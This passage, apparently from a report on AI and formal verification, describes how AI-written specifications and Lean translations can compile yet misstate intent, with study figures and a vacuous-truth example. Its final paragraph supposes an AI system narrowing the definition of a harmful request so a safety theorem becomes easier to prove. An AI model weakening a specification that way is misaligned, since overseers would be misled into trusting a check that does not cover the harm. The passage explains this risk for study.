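Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI to help with specifications, for example by suggesting them or by finding cases where two candidates disagree. Now that AI can write proofs easily, specifications are the harder part. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs share. Before starting a proof, someone has to decide whether it should cover memory errors, the order of the items, or programs blocking one another.

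Studies have found that AI-written specifications can have valid syntax but still describe the wrong thing. When researchers asked Claude to specify the Raft component of Etcd, a widely used database, it produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, specifications scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% expressed the intended meaning.

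A false claim can become provable when it is mistranslated into Lean, and the error is easy to miss. Researchers gave an AI system the deliberately false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). The system translated the step into Lean but declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the translated statement is vacuously true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

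Someone who knows the original problem can catch this mistake, just as the ACAS Xu team could compare a counterexample with the table. A requirement about harm has no such reference to check against. An AI system could define a harmful request as one that states a harmful purpose. The resulting theorem might be much easier to prove, but it would not cover requests whose harmful purpose is left unstated.
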